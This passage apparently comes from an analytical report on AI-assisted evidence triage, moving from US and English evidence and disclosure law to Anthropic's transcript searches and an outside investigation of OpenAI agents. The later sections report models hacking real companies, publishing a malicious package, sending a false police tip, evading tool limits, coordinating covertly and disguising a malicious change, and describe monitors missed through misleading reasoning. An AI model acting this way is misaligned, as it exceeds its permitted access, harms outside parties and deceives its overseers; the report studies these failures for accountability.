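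Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction, because it lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". Some lawyers have discussed abolishing the rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes a memo in which the committee's reporter, its academic adviser, warned that abolishing it could cause difficulties for simple machine-generated evidence.

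The low threshold in Rule 901(a) worries people who expect many deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. This is only partly reassuring, because a fake that fooled everyone in the courtroom would not have been challenged.

The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) to hold in reserve. A party alleging that AI fabricated an item of evidence would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than usual. The draft would stop a defendant from forcing a hearing merely by calling a video a deepfake. It would leave judges to decide whether a flag from a detection program, which may well be wrong, is enough to start an inquiry.

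### When the machine's output is the evidence

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. It suggested several factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other experts have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
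- whether specialists in the field generally accept it.

Rule 702 governs expert evidence, and since 2023 it has explicitly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

A triage system has more than one error rate, and a lawyer can easily quote the wrong one. If a party offers a flag as proof that a video shows a bomb, the court needs to know how often the system's flags are wrong. If the party offers an empty search as proof that no such video exists, the court needs to know how often the system misses such videos. Both rates have to come from tests on material similar to that in the case, because a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when its target is rarer than in the test.

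The precision of Relativity's aiR, the language model product described earlier, can vary widely between collections. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), it had 89% recall and 85% precision when compared with human reviewers. In Redgrave's opioid study, its recall was almost the same, but its precision was only 29%. A party that cited either study to prove how well the product worked in a new case would take a considerable risk.

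Rule 702 clearly applies if a testifying expert relies on AI, but not if a witness with no expertise presents the output. Furman gives the example of someone who ran a facial recognition search, "pressed the button", and has no idea how the system works. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin finds American evidence rules mostly adequate but identifies the same gap. He writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

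Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert evidence to AI output offered without an expert. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem the rule addresses was already occurring, especially in criminal cases, while a few said there was no problem yet. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert.

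In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" and would require notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would usually consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. They would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Investigators who kept a selection record and the unflagged items could answer many of these questions. Under the note, if nobody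 can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that the party offering the output has not proved it reliable. That party may still be able to prove reliability by having an expert explain the training and present good validation studies.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* reported that the earliest it could take effect was more than three years away. The advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether Rules 707 and 901(c) were needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

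Rule 707 is still a draft, so judges have to use the existing rules. These can still protect a defendant, because a judge can exclude evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. But without a specific rule, the result depends more on the individual judge and on whether the defendant's lawyer knows what to ask.

### A reasonable search, not a perfect one

Most triage in litigation never raises these questions, because nobody offers the scores to a jury. The software helps a party find documents to hand over. The opponent can challenge that search, but the court assesses the documents as evidence in their own right.

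American courts began to settle how to test machine-assisted evidence in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding, in which lawyers label sample documents and software learns to rank the rest. Peck acknowledged that the method was imperfect but pointed out that the rules of civil procedure require a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the needs of the case, not perfection. The approved protocol included a random sample of 2,399 emails, close to the popular sample size that Grossman and Cormack later criticised.

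In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would permit a party to use such software. He also warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, since that would encourage lawyers to keep using worse methods. His argument is strong because keyword searches did badly in the tests described earlier. But it supports testing all search methods equally, which could mean testing the older methods more rather than testing software less.

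English courts took a similar path. In *Pyrrho v MWB* (2016), the High Court endorsed predictive coding where both parties had agreed to it, considering factors that included cost, time, and the accuracy and consistency of human reviewers. Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* recounts that later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the court ordered predictive coding even though the parties in that case had not agreed to it. According to PLC Magazine (2026), parties in England's main business courts must now consider such tools when there are more than 50,000 documents.

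In 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to stop LinkedIn from filtering documents by keyword before reviewing them with generative AI. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a California antitrust case, had objected to the filtering. LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and gave the results to aiR, a generative AI tool that made the final decisions about relevance, while people checked only samples. Beeler found that the plaintiffs had not shown the searches were too narrow, and that skipping the filter would have meant processing several terabytes of data with the software.

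Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls *Schulte* the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions about relevance. Peck, now a lawyer at DLA Piper, presents the ruling as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*. It is a weaker precedent than Peck suggests, because the plaintiffs never objected to aiR itself. The ruling also leaves open how lawyers should measure error rates and what validation is sufficient, two of the questions that Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* had earlier listed for courts to answer.

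The order of the steps also matters when estimating how much LinkedIn missed. Suppose keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 90% of those. The whole search finds 63%, but a test of the AI alone would show 90%. Grossman and Cormack's model protocol avoids this by sampling the documents that keywords removed.

Elsewhere the law is less developed. England's practice direction permits technology-assisted review but does not address generative AI, according to the Law Society's *Generative AI in legal disclosure*. The Royal Gazette reports on a Bermuda case, which does not bind English judges, where expert evidence showed that generative AI would let a party comply faster and at a small percentage of the cost. The court considered the time and expense of manual review unrealistic in modern commercial litigation.

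Reasonableness is a sensible standard for deciding when a company may stop searching for emails. But a judge can approve a search that missed some, so an investigator can't rely on that approval to claim that a particular email never existed.

### The dispute over validation results

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate, and the number of people checking the AI. Beeler refused this too. American lawyers call such requests *discovery on discovery* because they seek information about how the other side searched, not about the facts of the case. Courts dislike them and usually require evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents under review, 204,444, and Beeler did not think this showed a deficiency.

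But an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to discover a deficiency. Without it, the plaintiffs must look for indirect signs, such as a reply to an email that LinkedIn never produced, or a month with strangely few documents. These signs can reveal a large gap in one place but are much less likely to reveal that a search missed a third of all relevant documents.

Companies have reasonable counterarguments. They know their own files best, and lawyers could spend months arguing about statistics instead of the case. A detailed prompt may also reveal how the lawyers see the dispute. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, advise clients to treat prompts as confidential legal work, though they acknowledge that courts have yet to settle this. The confidentiality argument is much weaker for validation results. A recall estimate with its sample size reveals hardly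 any strategy, and a careful company will already have calculated it.

Parties can agree to more openness than a judge would order. A week after *Schulte*, another magistrate judge in the same district approved an agreement between the parties in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists its terms. Each side must disclose:

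- the AI model, its version and where it runs;
- how the party chose the documents for AI review, and which types it excluded;
- all prompts, with any later change within three business days;
- the validation method and the size of the sample.

The agreement also sets an expectation that the elusion rate will not exceed 3%. A search can meet this expectation and still have very poor recall. In the running example, an elusion rate of 3% among the 990,000 videos set aside would mean 29,700 missed videos and a recall of about 6%. The other disclosures would at least let an opponent notice the poor recall.

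ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) advises lawyers to negotiate for error rates at the start. In *Schulte*, the protocol the parties agreed to in 2023 required them to disclose only their use of technology-assisted review. The advice is good for litigants with roughly equal power, but a victims' group may have little to offer an army or a large company in exchange for its error rates.

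Courts sometimes order more. In *FTC v. Uber*, decided on 2 July 2026 in the same district as *Schulte*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, complained that Uber's review would produce too few documents. eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that the FTC expected about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low", while Uber expected about 156,000. The FTC asked Judge Hixson to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, but he refused, noting that Uber had to finish by 13 July.

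If Uber's 156,000 documents were 75% of the relevant ones, a target of 85% would have produced about 21,000 more. But Hixson granted the FTC's other request, for a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as not relevant. This may have been more useful than the extra ten points, because it was a direct way to check whether the reviewers had defined relevance too narrowly. If they had, the software would have learned that definition and recall would have been measured against it, so even 85% recall would have left out documents that the FTC wanted.

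Uber had benefited from a similar arrangement. In 2025, a court hearing litigation over sexual assaults on passengers let the company audit samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had judged relevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

These decisions do not establish a general American rule. Berman and colleagues note that courts have long been split on how much a party must disclose about its software. In England, the parties discuss more at the start, setting out their proposed search methods in a joint document before they search. If one side later suspects a failure, the court can order further searches where that is reasonable and proportionate. Solicitors Journal's *Crane Bank v DFCU* describes a 2026 judgment that clarified when parties can obtain such orders.

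### UN fact-finding missions

A UN commission of inquiry has no opposing lawyer who can demand a sample of the material it discarded. It usually can't force anyone to hand over evidence, and the government it investigates may refuse to let it into the country. It also isn't bound by rules like 901 or 702. OHCHR's guidance emphasises careful assessment and corroboration. Investigators judge the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of what the source says, since an honest witness can be mistaken, and they look for independent information that supports the account. The commission explains its methods in its report.

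Commissions can add some of the testing a trial would provide. The commission on North Korea heard more than 80 witnesses in public, which let outsiders judge their testimony. It invited the North Korean government to take part and sent it the findings before publication. The government refused to cooperate, but a government that does reply may point out a wrong date or supply a video the commission didn't have.

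The UN's investigative mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar have to be stricter in one respect, because they prepare files for prosecutors. Their mandates cover exonerating as well as incriminating evidence, so one-sided filters cause them the same problem as they cause the ICC's prosecutor. A court may also examine their material years later, under rules they could not predict when they collected it.

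OHCHR's 2015 guidance does not require a commission to estimate the recall of a machine search, but it does require the commission to explain its methods, and that explanation is a natural place to publish an estimate. If the commission discloses only that AI helped staff review the footage, neither the government nor anyone else can tell whether the search was equally good at finding attacks by the other side.

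## Searching model transcripts for incidents at Anthropic

When an AI company searches its own records for misconduct by its models, it holds the logs, designs the search and decides what to publish. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published four accounts of such searches and what followed. Anthropic searched transcripts, which are logs of a model's runs that contain its instructions, written reasoning, actions and the results of those actions.

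### The July search

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Most of these were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the second day, the company had found three incidents, involving six runs:

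- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four separate runs, it broke into the real company's systems, where it reached several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
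- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

The instructions in every run told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company.

People could not have searched this quickly. At ten minutes a run, one person would need about 12 years to review 141,006 runs, and the runs behind these incidents each contained at least ten hours of model work. Speed mattered because neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

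Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, although the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a random 10% sample only a 47% chance.

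### The transcripts the search missed

The July search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but a second misconfiguration prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it found a machine belonging to an outside party, took control of it and read one person's personal information.

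In its report of 9 September, Anthropic attributes the omission to its reliance on an agentic search, in which an AI agent chooses its own steps. The company chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its description suggests that Claude never read the January run because of an error in deciding which transcripts to search. If so, this was a coverage gap, and the search may still have found every incident in the 141,006 runs.

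The July report's main claim still held after this discovery, because Anthropic had said how many runs it reviewed and what it found in them. But the statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was wrong. It would have remained true if Anthropic had written "the earliest incidents we have found".

Anthropic discovered the gap only when an outside request made it work out which transcripts METR should receive. A company could check for such gaps before its first search by comparing its list of transcripts with a separate record of what it ran, such as its computing bills or the evaluation partner's logs. An agentic search needs this check more than most, because an agent may take a different route each time. The search's selection record should therefore include every query the agent made and every transcript it opened.

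### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then searched a much broader collection of about 481 million transcripts. It included everything from the Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities. It also included training runs, the logs of subagents (copies of a model that handle parts of a larger task), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity.

The scan had two stages:

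1. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and set aside the other 471.8 million.
2. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million.

This design is sensible because a test that uses few resources removes most of the material before a more resource-intensive review begins. One person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 4,000 years to read the full collection and about 75 years to read the escalated transcripts.

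Incidents are hard to find because they are so rare. The four known ones involve seven runs, about one in every 69 million transcripts. If Claude wrongly flagged one in every thousand escalated transcripts, people would have to check 9,200 false alarms to find those seven runs. The main text of Anthropic's report does not include the number of transcripts Claude passed to people, the version of Claude that read the transcripts, or the instructions it had.

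### What "no other cases" supports

Anthropic reports that the scan found the four incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". The second finding is negative, so it can be no more reliable than the search.

The wording limits the claim to serious cases, and the design of the scan limits it further. An agent that damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems without touching the internet might leave nothing for the first stage to detect. The collection contained "many" of the evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, so it presumably left some out. In July, the company had said that it "generally" stores the logs of its benchmark tests, so it may not have kept all of them.

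Other organisations also test Claude. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's tests. Anthropic's September report does not cover that incident, so "no other cases" cannot mean that Claude did nothing similar elsewhere.

Reading a random sample of the 471.8 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would be the obvious way to check for missed transcripts within the collection, but the main text of the report mentions no such sample. Even if reviewers read a million of them and found nothing, the upper limit under the rule of three would be about 1,400 missed transcripts. To lower that limit to 100, they would have to read about 14 million, more than Claude read in the whole second stage.

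An empty sample would not rule out those 1,400 incidents, but there is no reason to think that so many exist. The first stage was probably good at catching incidents like the four, because a model that spends hours breaking into an outside company will almost certainly leave a web address or network address in its log. How often Claude dismissed a transcript that it should have flagged is harder to judge, and sampling is not much help with that either. If people reread 10,000 of the escalated transcripts that Claude had dismissed and found no incidents, there could still be about 2,800 among the rest.

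The only direct evidence about recall in the report is that the scan found all four known incidents. This gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 47%, because a scan with that recall would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). At that recall, finding four incidents would suggest that the scan had missed another four or five. Counting the seven runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of them were very similar attacks on the same company, so they are closer to one test than to four.

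Even the 47% figure is generous, because it depends on the four being a random sample of all serious incidents. Anthropic's own searches had already found all four, so they may be easier to find than the rest, and they all came from the same partner's environments. Staff also knew about them before the scan. A search adjusted until it finds the known cases will get four out of four, even if it misses most unknown ones.

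Comparing the two searches cannot reliably show how many incidents both missed, because the capture-recapture formula requires independent searches and the people who ran the second knew what the first had found. The July search found three incidents, the September scan found four, and three appear in both, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, with none missing.

Seeded test items would give a much better estimate of recall. If the scan found 29 out of 29 representative seeds, the lower bound on recall would be 90%, and 59 out of 59 would raise it to 95%. Anthropic could take seeds from the simulated versions of the incidents that it already built to study how its models behave. In one scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Someone outside the search team could remove the obvious signs of simulation from a few dozen of these transcripts and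 mix them into the 9.2 million transcripts. This would test only Claude's reading, so the first stage would need its own seeds.

### What the models believed

An investigator who finds a transcript still has to establish what it shows. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It based this judgment largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation.

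In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The new reading is based on several experiments. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received during its run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the original had clearly done so only about 1% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original could ignore the question and did so 27% of the time. But it described the results as part of a simulation another 72% of the time, so the method can't explain most of the gap.

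Researchers also edited the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue from there. At one of these points, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of continuations. This is difficult to reconcile with the July explanation that the model acted because of its mistaken belief. However, a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

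A third experiment undermined one of the more hopeful conclusions from July. The internal research model had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack, and Anthropic had written cautiously, based on that single run, that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. If each further set of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model could have continued much longer.

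The change did not alter the basic account of the first three incidents. The models had broken into the same organisations, and 15 systems had installed the package. Outside records can confirm events like these, but a model's written reasoning is closer to a suspect's statement and needs corroboration. Factual details can also be wrong. A day after publishing the September report, Anthropic corrected it to say that PyPI had removed the package in under an hour, not about 90 minutes, and that the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

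The September reading also has weaknesses. Anthropic used language models to classify many of the outputs and could not check them all by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between experimental conditions than in any single percentage. Its researchers found only weak evidence when they tried to interpret the models' internal activity, and they sometimes disagreed about what the results meant. Still, the new reading is worse for the company than the old one, which makes it more credible. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the most serious case.

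### Monitors and dismissed flags

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitors built after the incidents | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks by users | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions | Caught | Caught | Mostly missed |
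| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The top row is the least informative, because Anthropic built those monitors in response to these incidents. The second row also looks better than it is, because the classifiers reacted to the instructions for the exercise before the model had done anything. When researchers gave the classifiers only the model's actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns. This behavior is acceptable for stopping a customer who wants to attack someone. But if the classifiers were used to triage cybersecurity evaluations, they would probably flag nearly every run, including the thousands in which Claude attacked only the fictional target.

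The offline monitor, also a Claude model, missed the most serious incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results.

Claude was also the reader in the large scan. That scan found the Mythos 5 run, which Anthropic already knew about, but Claude might have dismissed an unknown run whose reasoning was equally persuasive. The reasoning here discussed the model's actions at length but gave a misleading account of them, whereas in Google's training run, described earlier, the reasoning left out the model's shortcuts.

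Hiding the reasoning from the monitor only partly solves the problem. The monitor caught the internal research model only after that model wrote about the harm it had caused, and flagged none of the actions or results themselves. Investigators could have a monitor read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and send the transcript to a person if either reading produces a flag. This would have caught all three incidents, but it doubles the reading and produces more false alarms.

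A correct flag is also useless if the person reviewing it dismisses it. This happened with Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Some contain flaws that allow reward hacks, so automated monitors look for them and people decide what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed an unspecified number of correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

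The reviewers were under pressure. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. During a freeze on all changes that began in April and lasted about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A blind second review of some dismissed flags would show how often reviewers dismiss them wrongly.

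### The false police tip

On 18 July, five days before the first search began, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

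Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The practical harm was therefore small, but that depended on a spam filter catching a tip the police didn't know about.

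Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that call, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

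Some of the cases involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents and says that those it has identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact. "To date" is an appropriate qualification, given what happened to the July count.

The October cases do not contradict the September finding, which covered only incidents at least as severe as the four. But that condition excluded a case in which a model sent false information to a murder inquiry. Many readers who saw "no other cases" in September would have been surprised to learn of it.

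Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company learned of it after 18 September, more than a week after publishing the results of the large scan. The tip's transcript may not have been among the 481 million scanned. If it was, the first stage should have escalated it because it involved a real website, and Claude must have either overlooked the problem or judged it too minor to report.

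Claude could easily have overlooked this transcript. A search for break-ins looks for stolen passwords and malicious code, but the transcript would show a model filling in a web form during a task that involved using websites. Finding it requires a different query, such as "Did the model tell a real person or organisation something false?" Each time investigators identify a new type of incident, they need to search the old transcripts again, which they can do only if the company has kept them.

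The police case is also the easiest of the October cases for an outsider to check, because the police had their own record of the tip. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers have to rely on the company's own account of most of the cases.

### METR's access

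Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. According to Anthropic, METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. Access to the wider set of transcripts is particularly valuable because, with only the seven known runs, METR could study why the models misbehaved but couldn't check whether Anthropic had missed other runs.

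Two other METR reviews show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, so readers at least know that they can't check most of the reasoning.

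A similar restriction would do less damage to an audit of the transcript search. METR could publish the size of each sample, the number of seeds and how many of them Claude found, and none of these figures would be useful to a competitor.

METR has also had to search its own evaluations, and wrote in August that it had conducted an initial scan and "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). This is a careful way to report a negative finding because it makes clear that the search was preliminary and the answer could change.

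## An outside investigation that relied on AI readers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later let three outsiders study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

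These investigators already knew that an attack had taken place and had to work out how and why, whereas Anthropic had been looking for incidents it didn't know about. The investigators still needed triage because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. They had one of OpenAI's own models choose and summarise most of what they saw.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the system from which they installed software. About 1,200 agents used Artifactory this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

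### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
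7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

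Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, one person would need about 160 years to read them all.

### How the collection grew

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts. The investigators asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain.

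The company under investigation had run its own triage search, and the investigators had only the results. On the second visit, they measured the search's recall by drawing 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found the transcripts for 3 of the 15, and OpenAI later found 6.

Samples of 15 are too small for a useful estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48% for 3 out of 15, and from about 16% to 68% for 6 out of 15. But they were enough to show that a lot was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some failed matches, the transcripts probably covered about 30% of the attack.

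For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search. It pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July in which either of the two models involved had mentioned the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. A new test of 100 random messages gave much better results:

| Result of the search for each message's author | Messages |
|---|---:|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
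| Found only the agent | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concludes that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports the 90% figure, with an interval of about 86% to 97%. "Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies, because the interval around 99 out of 100 starts just below 95%.

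Some of the activity is missing because an agent's computing environment reset and erased its recent history. In its later reasoning, one agent mentioned finding messages from itself that it did not remember sending.

The test would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because it starts from a sample of the board's messages and OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for the board's address. The investigators did find agents exchanging files elsewhere, though they judged this to be a small minority of the communication.

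A test for such agents has to start from records that OpenAI doesn't control. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If investigators traced a random 100 of those actions back to transcripts, they could estimate how much of the attack they had covered.

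The evidence is thinnest for the first ten days of the agreed period, which began on 26 June. OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from those days.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which made it hard to establish which agent had done something first. The investigators found moments when an agent saw the real time, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and tried to predict it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

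That result is less impressive than it sounds, as the investigators acknowledge, because known times tend to cluster and so the test mostly covered stretches where estimation was easy. The worst error was about nine hours. As a further check, the investigators asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and their estimates were within a few minutes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader

The main reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model.

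The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. In each sweep, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a summary. The investigators read some of the underlying passages themselves. But Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what it wrote for three of the sweeps.

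Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol was also too lenient towards the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a label that made it look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, which was worse than having no second review because that agent had the same bias. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

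METR also could not rule out that Sol lied. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident they would have detected any.

This leniency does little harm to findings that people can check directly, such as the agents' plans for Hugging Face, which anyone with access to the board can read. It does much more harm to the finding that the agents only rarely reasoned about hiding from humans. If Sol tends to describe deception as harmless, its misses will be concentrated in the passages this search was supposed to find. The report acknowledges that the sweeps could have missed much clearer examples.

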